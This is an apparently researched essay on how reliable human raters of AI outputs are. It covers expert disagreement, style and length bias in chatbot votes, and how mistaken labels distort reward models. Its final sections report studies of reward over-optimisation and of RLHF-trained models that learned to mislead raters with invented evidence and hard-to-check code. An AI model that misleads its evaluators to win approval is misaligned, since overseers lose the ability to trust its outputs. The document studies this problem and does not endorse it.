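Training helped, but a second linguist still found fewer than half of the errors that the first had marked. Linguists were seven to ten points better than untrained raters at matching another linguist's choice of translation, yet they disagreed with each other on a quarter of the pairs. Part of their lead may come from shared habits, since the reference choices were made by other linguists. The competition's annotators followed different instructions, so their low figures don't reflect only their skill.

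Untrained raters did worse than linguists mainly because they missed errors. About 47% of the errors they did mark matched one that a linguist had marked, compared with 44% of the errors marked by another linguist.

Professionals overlook errors too. For *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) asked professional translators to correct existing error markings in translations, without telling them who had made the markings. The translators left 81 to 83% of their own markings unchanged and added 30 to 41% more. When reviewing a colleague's markings, they left 62 to 67% unchanged and added 55 to 59% more. Some apparent disagreement between experts therefore comes from experts missing different errors. Two translators' rankings of English–German translations matched about 57% of the time before this second pass and about 65% after it, counting ties as a third possible verdict.

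However, people who check someone else's work can miss its mistakes. Riley and colleagues added false error markings to one document in each language pair. On average, the translators left 13% of these false markings unchanged in one pair and 25% in the other, and one translator left 79%.

### When the pools have different tastes

A translation can contain a mistake that a careful reader would accept once someone pointed it out, but in fiction, trained and ordinary readers can like different things. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had writers from leading American writing programmes and several AI models imitate famous authors in passages of up to 450 words. Then 28 of these writers and 516 college-educated general readers compared human passages with AI ones, without knowing which was which.

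When the AI models were prompted with instructions and examples, the trained writers judged the AI passage better written about 27% of the time, based on the study's odds ratios. General readers chose it about 57% of the time. The general readers agreed with one another only slightly more than chance (kappa was 0.08), but as a group they leaned towards the AI passages, so adding more general readers would not bring the group's judgment closer to that of the trained writers.

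The gap also depended on the model. After the researchers trained ChatGPT further on each author's complete works, the trained writers chose the AI passage for quality 58% of the time and the general readers 70%, so both groups now preferred it more often than not. A company whose crowd workers and experts agree about one model could be wrong to assume they will agree about the next.

The trained writers may not have been the better judges. They had written the human passages, although nobody judged their own, and their preferences may reflect what their programmes taught them. A publisher of literary fiction might want their labels, while a company making bedtime stories for a general audience might prefer the other judges' labels.

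### What divides physicians

Physicians share more training and a more definite goal than readers of fiction do, but they also disagree about AI outputs. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical chatbots, includes cases in which physicians read a conversation and decide whether the chatbot's reply meets a stated criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these yes-or-no judgements by 186 physicians. Usually two physicians judged each case, and they disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

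The researchers divided the variance in the judgements into three parts.

| Source | Share of variance | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 2.4% | Some physicians say yes more often than others |
| Criterion | 15.8% | Replies meet some criteria more often than others |
| Residual | 81.8% | Everything else |

Physicians account for only a small share, so their general harshness or leniency hardly matters. Removing the votes of seven physicians whose judgements stood out lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. No two of the 26 medical specialties had significantly different disagreement rates after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

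Much of the residual reflects real differences between replies rather than disagreement among physicians, because the statistical model has no term for the individual case. If every physician agreed on every case and replies met all criteria equally often, the residual would still be 100%.

We can roughly estimate that about 70% of the residual variance is disagreement between physicians over the same case, and the rest is differences between cases on which they agree. When two people give yes-or-no labels, the variance within a case is half the rate at which they disagree. Physicians disagree about 22% of the time here, which gives a variance of 0.11. Subtracting the 0.004 that comes from general leniency leaves about 0.106 of the total residual of 0.148.

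That 70% has more than one cause. Two physicians may react differently to a particular reply, or the same physician may judge it differently on another day. HealthBench can't separate these explanations because no physician judged the same case twice. In the study of breast biopsies, pathologists contradicted their own earlier readings of atypia almost half the time, so day-to-day variation could be large.

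*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) gives a rough idea of how often people change their preferences between chatbot answers. Ten people compared answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT, and repeated 75 of these comparisons three days later. They preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. Ten people is a small sample, and some of the changes may have been to a tie. But a lack of expertise does not explain the changes, because nobody else could know better which answer these people wanted.

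### Borderline replies and missing information

Borgohain and Mariathas report that physicians agreed about clearly good and clearly bad replies and split on borderline ones. This is partly true by definition, because they measured quality by the share of physicians who said yes, so a reply that split two physicians scored 50% and counted as borderline. When they used a quality score that left out the case in question, it was still linked to disagreement but explained only about 3% of the variation.

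Their more useful finding concerns missing information. For 8,526 of the cases, a separate group of physicians had tagged whether anything about the conversation was uncertain.

| Type of uncertainty | Disagreement rate | Odds of disagreement, compared with no uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2% | – |
| Medical uncertainty only | 13.4% | 1.01 times |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% | 2.55 times |

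Missing context made physicians about twice as likely to disagree, while genuine medical uncertainty made no detectable difference. This is probably because physicians who know the evidence is unsettled can agree that a good reply should say so. But if a parent asks how much medicine to give a child without mentioning the child's weight, each physician has to assume a weight, and their assumptions may differ.

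This suggests that giving raters the missing facts could be an inexpensive way to make labels more reliable. The benefit may be modest, because the tags explained only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement, and conversations that lack context may also differ from the others in other ways. Adding the facts would also change what the labels measure. Real users leave out important details, and developers need to know whether the model asks for them. Criteria about seeking context had the highest disagreement rate of the seven groups in HealthBench, at 30%.

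It is also hard to tell in advance which cases need more raters. A model that used features such as reply length and the criterion's wording scored 0.58 at separating disputed cases from undisputed ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Models that used a numerical summary of the full text did no better than guessing.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) argues that some experts disagree because they hold different principles, and that averaging their scores hides this. Three certified psychiatrists judged 360 replies by four AI models to invented messages about mental health. After practising together for 90 minutes with a written guide, each psychiatrist scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including correctness, empathy and potential harm.

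The psychiatrists agreed poorly on all eight criteria. The intraclass correlation for a single psychiatrist ranged from 0.087 for boundaries (how clearly a reply explained the chatbot's limits) to 0.295 for active listening. They also disagreed more about suicide and self-harm than about most other topics. Scores for replies about suicidal thoughts deviated by 0.60 points on average, compared with 0.46 for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. Replies about hallucinations were disputed just as much as those about suicide, but seven of the ten most disputed replies concerned suicide or self-harm.

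The three psychiatrists, A, B and C, differed in consistent ways. A gave a higher score than C in 52% of comparisons and a lower score in only 15%, which random errors would not produce. In interviews afterwards, A said they first asked whether a reply could hurt someone. B cared most about whether it would encourage the person to seek help, and C about whether it suited the person's culture and circumstances.

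Their scores for boundaries best fit the idea that they disagreed on principle. C gave high marks only when a reply explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI, not a professional, and gave 92% of replies a 2. A was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. If A gives a reply 4 and C gives it 2, the average is 3, which reflects neither rater's judgment.

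This is good evidence that the psychiatrists were not simply careless, but weaker evidence that they held three different clinical philosophies. The study had only one psychiatrist for each outlook, so it cannot distinguish an outlook from a personal habit. The interviews also came after the scoring, so the psychiatrists may have found reasons for scores they had given by instinct. Jafari and colleagues call for replication with other panels.

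The written guide could have caused some of the disagreement about boundaries. Its description of a 2 combined giving no disclaimer with straying into diagnosis or treatment, so a reply that gave no disclaimer but sensibly suggested seeing a doctor fitted none of the five levels well. C's strict standard was close to the description of a 4, which required a clear statement of the chatbot's role. A better guide might have reduced the disagreement between A and C without either having to give up a principle.

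The harm scores fit the proposed explanation badly. The guide defines a 5 as no foreseeable harm, so C's averages of 4.73 for severity and 4.78 for likelihood, the highest of the three, mean that C rated the replies least harmful. Jafari and colleagues say instead that C considered them more harmful than the others did, in keeping with C's low scores for empathy and boundaries. Averages that high also suggest that few replies looked dangerous, and such a narrow range of scores would lower the correlations even if the psychiatrists judged well.

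Experts do not always differ this much over how a reply treats someone's feelings. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) describes conversations in which no expert called a reply dismissive when another called it validating. The physicians in HealthBench also differed little in how strict they were overall. They answered yes or no to a specific criterion, which may leave less room for a personal standard than a five-point score for boundaries.

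C's stricter standard, like pathologists' different thresholds for atypia, would matter less if the psychiatrists chose between two replies instead of scoring each one. To test whether the remaining disagreements come from clinical philosophy, researchers could recruit several psychiatrists of each outlook and check whether they agree more with their own group than with the others.

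## Why raters fall back on length, confidence and style

A rater who can't tell which of two answers is correct still has to pick one, and often goes by something easier to see, such as which answer is longer or sounds more certain. This is cue substitution, and research on clinical judgement has produced a model of when it makes a rater less accurate.

### The lens model

In the 1940s the psychologist Egon Brunswik described judgement as seeing the world through a lens of cues. A shopper can't see directly whether a banana is ripe, but can see its colour, which is a good cue, and its sticker, which is a useless one. A rater can't see an answer's quality directly either, only cues such as its length, tone, layout and sources, and whichever claims the rater can check. The rater's judgements will be accurate if the cues predict quality and the rater weights each one about right.

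Hammond, Hursch and Todd turned this idea into an equation in 1964. Its main part is

accuracy = G × Re × Rs

Accuracy here is the correlation between a rater's judgements and true quality, not the percentage of correct labels. Re is how well the best weighted sum of the cues predicts quality. Rs is how well a weighted sum of the same cues predicts the rater's judgements, so it measures consistency. G is the correlation between those two weighted sums, which shows how closely the rater's weights match the best ones. The full equation has a second term for anything useful that a weighted sum misses, such as two cues that matter only in combination.

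Suppose the best prediction of quality gives correctness a weight of 0.95 and polished style a weight of 0.30, and the two cues are unrelated. A rater who judges only by correctness has a G of about 0.95. If the rater can't check the next answers and judges by style instead, G falls to 0.30.

| | Rater goes by correctness | Rater goes by style |
|---|---|---|
| G (match of weights) | 0.95 | 0.30 |
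| Re (predictability of quality) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Rs (consistency) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Correlation with quality | 0.77 | 0.24 |
| Picks the better of two answers | 78% | 58% |
| Makes the same choice again | 80% | 80% |

(The last two rows assume normal distributions and lapses that are random each time.)

The rater is as consistent as before but is now right only slightly more often than chance, and agreement between raters would not reveal the drop in accuracy.

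The table counts correctness as a cue even when the rater can't see it. An analyst who counted only visible cues would also get 0.24, but would attribute the low score to Re, because style alone predicts quality poorly. Including correctness is more useful if the rater could have checked the answer with more time or a search engine.

### Consistent clinicians with the wrong weights

In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) used the lens model equation to explain why formulas fitted to clinicians' judgements diagnosed patients better than the clinicians did. The clinicians had judged 861 patients from personality test scores. For the typical clinician, G was 0.68, Re was 0.46 and Rs was 0.77. Their product is 0.24, and adding the equation's second term gives 0.28, the clinician's actual correlation with the correct diagnosis.

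A formula always gives the same output for the same inputs, so its Rs is 1 and its accuracy is G × Re, or 0.31. That small improvement was enough for 25 of the 29 formulas to beat the clinicians they were derived from. Perfect consistency raises the main part of the equation from 0.24 to 0.31, while perfect weights would raise it slightly more, from 0.24 to 0.35.

Goldberg also found that a clinician's consistency was unrelated to accuracy, so a hospital could not have identified its best diagnosticians by picking the most consistent ones. Averaging the judgments of all 29 clinicians raised the correlation to 0.35, mostly by removing individual lapses. It barely changed the weights, with G rising only from 0.68 to 0.72.

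### Confident answers and missed errors

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether an answer's tone affects the errors people notice. The researchers gave AI models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or cautiously. One group of crowd workers marked errors in the answers, and another scored their overall quality. The researchers also checked a sample of 300 answers themselves.

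| Hidden instruction | Answers with factual errors, according to crowd workers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers reported more errors in cautious answers than in authoritative ones, while the researchers found the opposite. The workers reported more than half as many errors as the researchers did in cautious answers, but less than a tenth as many in authoritative answers, even though their instructions told them to look facts up on Google or Wikipedia.

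The instructions changed more than the tone. Cautious answers also tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, which may be why they contained fewer errors. That doesn't explain why the crowd workers missed so many of the errors in authoritative answers. Hosking and colleagues concede that their own checks were not strictly unbiased. Each percentage also comes from only about 50 to 60 answers, so chance could easily explain the difference between 20.3% and 24.6%, though not the difference between 2.2% and 24.6%.

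Answers that sounded more assertive also got higher quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68. Some of the higher scores may be deserved, since an answer that is likely to be correct needs less hedging.

In a related experiment with 900 answers, refusing to answer lowered the quality score more than any other fault, and much more than factual errors did. Refusals are easy to spot, and crowd workers' chance-corrected agreement on them was 0.94, against 0.64 on factual errors. Raters may reasonably consider a refusal worse than an answer with one wrong date. But they also marked answers as less factual when the researchers had secretly swapped in a reply to a different question, even though answering the wrong question doesn't make a statement false. They seem to have formed an overall impression first and then judged the details to match it.

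Wu and Aji (2025), in *Style Over Substance*, asked crowd workers, experts and AI models to compare answers with deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors were rated higher than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Rating accuracy separately from other qualities made the AI judges considerably better at assessing accuracy, but did not significantly help the crowd workers. This makes sense if the crowd workers couldn't see the errors, because rating accuracy separately doesn't help anyone find them.

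The same pattern appears in answers to programming questions. Hosking and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Kabir and colleagues in which people preferred ChatGPT's answers to human ones 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. Kabir's team attributed these preferences to the answers' wordy, chatty style.

Raters can also use agreement with their own opinions as a cue. A rater who believes something false will tend to find an answer that repeats it more convincing, like the user who dismissed accurate replies about COVID vaccines as propaganda. Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that optimising models for people's preferences can sacrifice truthfulness for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Unlike length, this cue depends on who is judging. The errors of raters with opposite opinions would partly cancel, but a popular misconception would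 bias most raters the same way.

### Length and formatting in public votes

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a website where people ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. It ranks models with the Bradley-Terry formula. In 2024 the site's operators began to publish a second ranking that adjusts for style, which LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains. They added a term to the formula:

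log odds that A wins = (strength of A − strength of B) + γ × (difference in style)

For length, the difference is (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B), rescaled so that different style features are comparable. Twenty extra words therefore count for much more when the answers are 20 and 40 words long than when they are 500 and 520. The size of γ measures how strongly the feature is associated with winning votes.

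The estimate of γ was 0.249 for length and at most 0.031 for headings, lists or bold text. If two models are equally strong, an answer that is one standard deviation longer should win about 56% of the votes. After the adjustment, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini fell from sixth place to 11th and xAI's Grok-2-mini from sixth to 18th, while Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to tenth.

Leaderboards have since adjusted for more features. Chen, Chiang and Li (2025), in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, added emoji and emotional tone to the features Arena's method adjusts for. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a ranking that also adjusts for loading time, which isn't part of the answer's text.

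An adjusted ranking estimates how models would do if their answers had the same style. It doesn't establish that the votes for longer answers were mistaken. Suppose model A beats model B 60% of the time and its answers are one standard deviation longer. The adjustment lowers A's expected win rate to about 54%, whether the extra words are padding or necessary explanation.

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) applied a similar correction to an AI judge that favoured long answers. This raised the correlation between the judge's ranking of models and the Chatbot Arena ranking from 0.94 to 0.98, which suggests that the judge had favoured length even more than Arena's voters did. But Arena did not yet adjust its own ranking for style, so the higher correlation shows closer agreement with voters who may have overvalued length themselves.

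In a newer analysis of Arena votes, *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) measured accuracy alongside style. They used 115,396 votes from 2024 and 2025 and had an AI model score the accuracy of every answer from 0 to 10. They then estimated how often a user with average tastes would choose one answer over another that differed in only one respect.

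| Difference between the answers | First answer wins |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of 7 against 3 | 73% |
| Longer by one standard deviation | 60% |
| Accuracy of 10 against 7 | 57% |
| Includes a table | 54% |

One standard deviation in length is roughly a tripling, judging by the spread of lengths in the data. Users mostly rejected answers with serious errors, but tripling an answer's length helped it slightly more than raising its accuracy from 7 to 10. The lens model would predict this if users can see serious errors but not subtle ones.

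But the accuracy scores are imperfect. A second AI judge often disagreed with the first on middling scores, and random scoring errors tend to make accuracy look less important to users than it is. An estimated 9% of users also preferred shorter answers and 46% disliked emoji, so a leaderboard that applies one correction to everybody will misrepresent many users' preferences.

### Citations as a sign of research

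An answer with links to sources looks better researched, but a reader has to open the links to find out whether they support it. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 12,000 votes on answers from AI models that can search the web. An answer with one standard deviation more citations would win about 55% of the time against an otherwise similar one (coefficient 0.209).

The researchers then used an AI system to check whether the cited pages supported the claims in about 800 conversations. Citations that supported the claim had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant citations 0.27, so users rewarded both about equally. Citations that contradicted the claim made no detectable difference.

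Miroyan and colleagues emphasise that these are correlations. A detailed answer makes more claims and so has more citations of every kind, and users may have been rewarding the detail. Some of the irrelevant citations were also attached to claims that differed only subtly from the cited page. Still, if users had been checking the links, the irrelevant citations should have helped much less than the good ones.

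Researchers who judged answers to scientific questions behaved differently. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analysed 12,249 comparisons from the SciArena dataset. The 102 researchers who made the comparisons had access to the cited sources. Length had no significant effect on which answer won. An answer with one standard deviation more citations was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win, but spreading the citations over more sources made it 1.8 points more likely to win.

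The two studies are hard to compare because the questions differed and Hou and colleagues also adjusted for how much content was unique to each answer. Unique content raised an answer's chances of being preferred by 4.2 points, and some of the apparent preference for length in other studies may be a preference for content. But the result does show that a preference for more citations is not universal. In a second, much smaller dataset, people with PhDs also penalised answers whose citations did not match their reference lists, so at least some of them must have checked the citations.

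### Longer answers can be better

A longer legal memo may cover an exception that a shorter one leaves out, and headings help a lawyer find it. Raters who prefer long, well-organised answers may therefore be recognising real merit. A statistical analysis of votes cannot rule this out, as LMSYS acknowledges about its own adjustment for length and style.

For the first stage of *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) told an AI model to produce legal work at three levels of quality, and 51 practising lawyers compared the results on 30 tasks. The intended better output was also longer in 99.3% of comparisons, which made length and quality almost impossible to separate. The lawyers chose the intended better output 66.9% of the time, far less often than someone who always chose the longer document would have.

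The researchers then reversed the lengths by replacing each weaker output with a new version that was longer than the excellent one by about as many words as the old version had been shorter. Twelve of the lawyers judged 300 of these pairs, all of which they had seen in their original form. The excellent output's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

A simple model divides the original advantage into two parts. Suppose that length adds L to the excellent output's win rate when that output is longer and subtracts L when it is shorter, while everything else adds Q both times. Then

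0.5 + Q + L = 0.703

0.5 + Q − L = 0.437

so L is 0.133 and Q is 0.070. Length accounts for about 66% of the excellent output's original advantage over a coin flip. The remaining 34% is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 6% to 57%.

This still doesn't prove that the lawyers were biased. The model wrote new text to reach the required length, and some of it may have been useful analysis. Also, the "excellent" outputs were excellent only in the sense that the model was instructed to make them so. Yang and colleagues accept that they can't separate a bias towards length from a preference for the added content.

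Two other results suggest that many lawyers relied on a quick impression. The median comparison took less than two minutes, although in half of the original pairs the documents differed by about 600 words or more. The size of that difference also had little effect on the win rate. The better output won 64.0% of the time in the quarter of pairs with the smallest difference in length and 65.7% in the quarter with the largest. If the lawyers had been rewarding extra analysis, a much longer document should have had a bigger advantage.

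### Separating merit from bias

Researchers have two good ways to test whether raters are recognising merit. They can change the style of randomly chosen answers while keeping the content fixed, for example by deleting every "perhaps" or adding sentences that repeat earlier ones. If raters' choices change, the edit must be the reason. They can also use questions with known answers and measure whether style affects how often raters choose correctly.

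The most informative experiment would combine the two. Each rater would see one correct and one incorrect answer, and a coin flip would decide which one sounded confident. If raters chose the correct answer 85% of the time when it sounded confident and 55% of the time when the incorrect answer did, tone would be moving their accuracy 15 points in either direction from an average of 70%. Better content could not explain that difference, because the tone was assigned at random.

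*Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026) reports an experiment in which people answered questions with known answers after seeing an AI model's output. When the output was wrong, people were more likely to answer correctly if it was of medium length than if it was short or long. When the output was right, length made little difference. Participants did not compare two outputs, so the result may not carry over to preference labels, but it gives reason not to assume that longer text is always more misleading.

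Even a perfect experiment cannot determine what the label is supposed to measure. If two answers contain the same facts, a rater looking for the more useful one can sensibly choose the more readable one, but that choice is a bias if the rater is supposed to judge accuracy.

### Does the bias grow with difficulty?

The lens model implies that raters will rely more on style when correctness is harder to see. Several of these studies contain relevant evidence, most of it indirect.

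Fradkin and colleagues found that accuracy mattered less to users on prompts where the winning answers tended to be long and heavily formatted. Moving one standard deviation towards such prompts multiplied the penalty for inaccuracy by 0.58, which lowered a perfect answer's win rate against one that scored 7 from 57% to 54%. These prompts may well call for answers that are harder to check, but nobody measured that. The AI judge may also have scored such answers less reliably, which would make accuracy look less important.

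In *Search Arena*, the coefficient for length was 0.156 when users wanted to look up a fact and 0.334 across all questions. A single fact is usually easier to check than an analysis or a recommendation. It also takes fewer words to state, so users had good reason to care less about length.

The lawyers did not clearly rely more on length when the outputs were closer in quality. Length accounted for about 65% of the excellent output's advantage over the weakest output and about 68% of its advantage over the middle one, which should have been the closer call. With 300 judgements from 12 people, that difference is too small to be meaningful. Arena's separate ranking for hard prompts is also inconclusive. Adjusting for style moved GPT-4o-mini down seven places in that ranking, compared with five overall, but it moved Grok-2-mini down eight places, compared with 12 overall. Users may also be able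 to judge answers easily even when the prompt is hard for a model.

The researchers who acted as raters in SciArena judged demanding scientific material and showed no significant preference for longer responses. They knew the subject and could open the sources, so the lens model would predict this result if difficulty depends on the rater as well as the question.

None of these studies varied only how hard the answers were to judge. Researchers could do this by giving two groups of raters the same pairs of answers, with the same random edits to tone, and showing the correct answers to only one group. If difficulty makes people rely on style, a confident tone should sway the group without the correct answers more, and the gap should be widest on questions that few people could answer unaided.

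## What training does with mistaken labels

When raters can't tell which answer is correct, some of their labels will be wrong, and a company will usually train on them anyway. The harm depends more on whether the mistakes consistently favor the same kind of answer than on how many there are.

### Random slips and a shared bias

Suppose one answer deserves a reward 1 higher than another, so that by the Bradley-Terry formula it should win 73% of comparisons. Now suppose raters click the wrong button on a random share e of them. If P is the answer's chance of winning without these slips, it now wins either because it deserved to and nobody slipped, or because it should have lost and somebody did:

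(1 − e)P + e(1 − P) = e + (1 − 2e)P

When e is 0.2, the win rate falls from 73% to 64%, and the reward model learns a gap of about 0.57 instead of 1. It learns a true gap of 2 as 0.99, and it can't learn a gap above 1.39, because even a perfect answer loses a fifth of the time. The learned scores are closer together than the true ones, but they stay in the same order as long as raters mislabel fewer than half of the comparisons. The company can make up for the noise by collecting about three times as many labels.

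When most raters reward a surface feature, the reward model learns the true gap between two answers plus the raters' bias. If the better answer has a true gap of +0.5 but loses 0.8 for its plain style, the model learns a gap of −0.3 and the better answer wins only 43% of comparisons.

The table gives the chance that the better of these two answers wins a majority of the labels, first with 20% random slips and no bias, then with the bias and no slips.

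| Labels collected | Random slips | Shared bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 43% |
| 11 | 69% | 31% |
| 101 | 93% | 7% |
| 1,001 | over 99.99% | under 0.01% |

A single label is almost equally unreliable in both cases, but with a thousand labels the company will almost certainly be right in one case and wrong in the other.

A bias of 0.8 is large. In the Arena votes, one standard deviation of extra length gave an answer an advantage of only about 0.25, so length alone would rarely create a bias of 0.8 against a good answer. But even a bias of 0.25 against the better answer reverses every comparison in which that answer leads by less than 0.25.

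Random mistakes also do some damage if they cluster on hard questions. Suppose raters mislabel 5% of easy comparisons and 40% of hard ones. A true reward gap of 1 then shrinks to 0.89 on an easy question and 0.19 on a hard one, so training rewards the model about a fifth as much for getting the hard question right as for getting the easy one right.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) tested how well reward models can be trained on randomly noisy labels. A large reward model served as the rater and labelled up to 300,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models on these labels and used them to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers to new prompts. In one version, they drew each label at random with probabilities from the Bradley-Terry formula, which changed 33.6% of the labels.

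The best quality they could reach, as scored by the large model, still rose roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of labels, as it had without noise, though the curve fitted slightly less well. This is encouraging, but the noise fell mostly on close pairs, where a wrong label does the least harm. The large model also supplied both the labels and the final scores, so the experiment could not include mistakes that a rater makes consistently.

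### Searching for answers that score well

Mistakes that raters share do more harm once a company trains a model on the raters' scores, because training reinforces high-scoring answers, including those whose faults they miss.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. Sixty answers are correct, 30 have a fault that raters notice, and ten have a fault that raters miss, so raters approve 70. If training eliminates the kinds of answer that raters reject and leaves the rest in the same proportions, about 86% of the new answers (60 in 70) are correct. The model has improved, but raters now approve all of its wrong answers, whereas before they caught three in four.

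The outcome is worse if the model can't find the right answers to those 30 questions but can learn to hide the faults in its answers. Approval then rises from 70% to 100% while the number of correct answers stays at 60, and the raters' error rate rises from 10% to 40%. This is more likely on hard questions, where a convincing answer may be much easier to produce than a correct one.

### Over-optimisation without any wrong labels

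In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far a developer can optimise against an imperfect reward model. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model from the InstructGPT project in place of people and called its scores "gold". This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always choosing the one it scored higher. The team trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of these labels, then optimised against them using reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

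At first the gold score rose along with the smaller model's score. Past a certain point the smaller model's score kept rising and the gold score fell, which researchers call over-optimisation. For best-of-n, the gold score followed a simple curve:

gold score = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the selected answers are from what the model would normally write (it is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard statistical distance). The coefficient α is the initial rate of improvement, and β determines how quickly the improvement reverses. The gold score peaks at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance the gain is gone. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, then successfully predicted results for values up to 60,000. Reward models did better when they were larger or trained on more labels.

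Random error alone would not produce this fall in quality. If a score is true quality plus independent error, both normally distributed with the same variance, then on average half of any gain in the score is a gain in quality, so quality still rises, only more slowly than the score. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike any in the labelled data. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training pairs, the reward model learns to favour length, and optimisation then pushes length well past the point where it helps.

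The gold model defined what counted as right, so none of the 100,000 labels was wrong. The experiment therefore covers mistakes a reward model makes in copying its labels. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out a second problem, labels that don't match what people want.

New labels fix only one of the two problems. If a model starts writing 2,000-word answers that raters dislike, new comparisons will train the reward model to stop favouring them. But if the raters like those answers, or can't spot the false claim on the third page, the new labels will contain the same mistake.

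### Training a model for approval

Gao and colleagues' experiment used no human raters. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training a model for approval makes its mistakes harder for people to catch.

The experiments used two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Several people working without a time limit had already determined the correct answer. In the second, the model wrote programs to solve difficult coding problems. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests for its problem, 34 on average.

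The raters for the first task were 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They could consult the passage and had three minutes to judge each argument. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own test cases. Both groups earned more for correct judgements. They saw outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which, and nobody saw the same question twice.

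The researchers used three reward signals. For the passages, they used one reward model trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and another trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests. This reward was meant to imitate the raters, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot. Its correlation with the raters' verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between raters (0.63).

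| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Passages, Arena reward | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Training barely made the outputs more correct in any of the three settings. When raters judged outputs from the model trained with the task-specific reward, they were less accurate than random guessing.

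Error rates rose for at least 71% of raters in every setting, so a few gullible raters don't explain the result. Laziness doesn't explain it either, because raters used the full three minutes on the passages both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs from the trained model.

The outputs suggest how the raters went wrong. Before training, the model sometimes started out defending one option and ended up defending the other. After training, it argued consistently for the wrong option and supported it with invented evidence that raters found convincing. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, so raters relied more on their own tests. In one case, a wrong program from the trained model passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests. The model's program for the same problem before training passed 58.3% of the official tests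 but failed the rater's first test.

Wen and colleagues also trained versions of the models on true correctness. These versions gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled raters far less often than those of the models trained for approval. This suggests that flawed rewards caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself.

### A model that never saw the passage

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on this work and found a serious problem in its code, which they report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2025). During training, the model received only the first few hundred tokens of each passage. GPT-4o classified 86 to 88% of these shortened passages as lacking enough information to answer the question. The reward models received none of the passage. The model could rarely work out the right option and the reward models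 could not recognise it, so training could improve little except how convincing the argument sounded.

They then repaired the Arena reward setting, one of the three, by switching to a newer model, giving it and the reward model the whole passage, and having it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original study it had stayed at about 50%. When they removed the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing passages therefore explain why the model failed to learn the task, but the choice of model or prompt must also have contributed to the original result.

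The programming task had a milder version of the same fault. The experiment's code truncated about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether the repaired model's remaining mistakes were harder to catch. The example of the 100 answers shows that this can happen even when accuracy improves. The researchers also accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and dispute only how well this experiment measures the effect in ordinary training.

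Wen's team replied that the limited information was deliberate, because real raters can't check long sources either. But the published paper doesn't mention this, and a developer who found such a fault would normally fix it. The results for the passages are therefore weak evidence about mistaken labels. The people whose judgements trained the task-specific reward model had no time limit, and the model's main handicap was that its input left out what the argument was about.

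The study still describes what can happen when neither the model nor its judge can determine the truth. This is unusual for questions about a short story, but it could be common for forecasts or research plans.

### Would slower raters be fooled?

Another objection is that raters given three minutes are easier to fool than raters in practice. Most adults would need about 15 minutes to read a 5,000-token passage, and the raters' error rates were over 40% before training, so many were probably already close to guessing.

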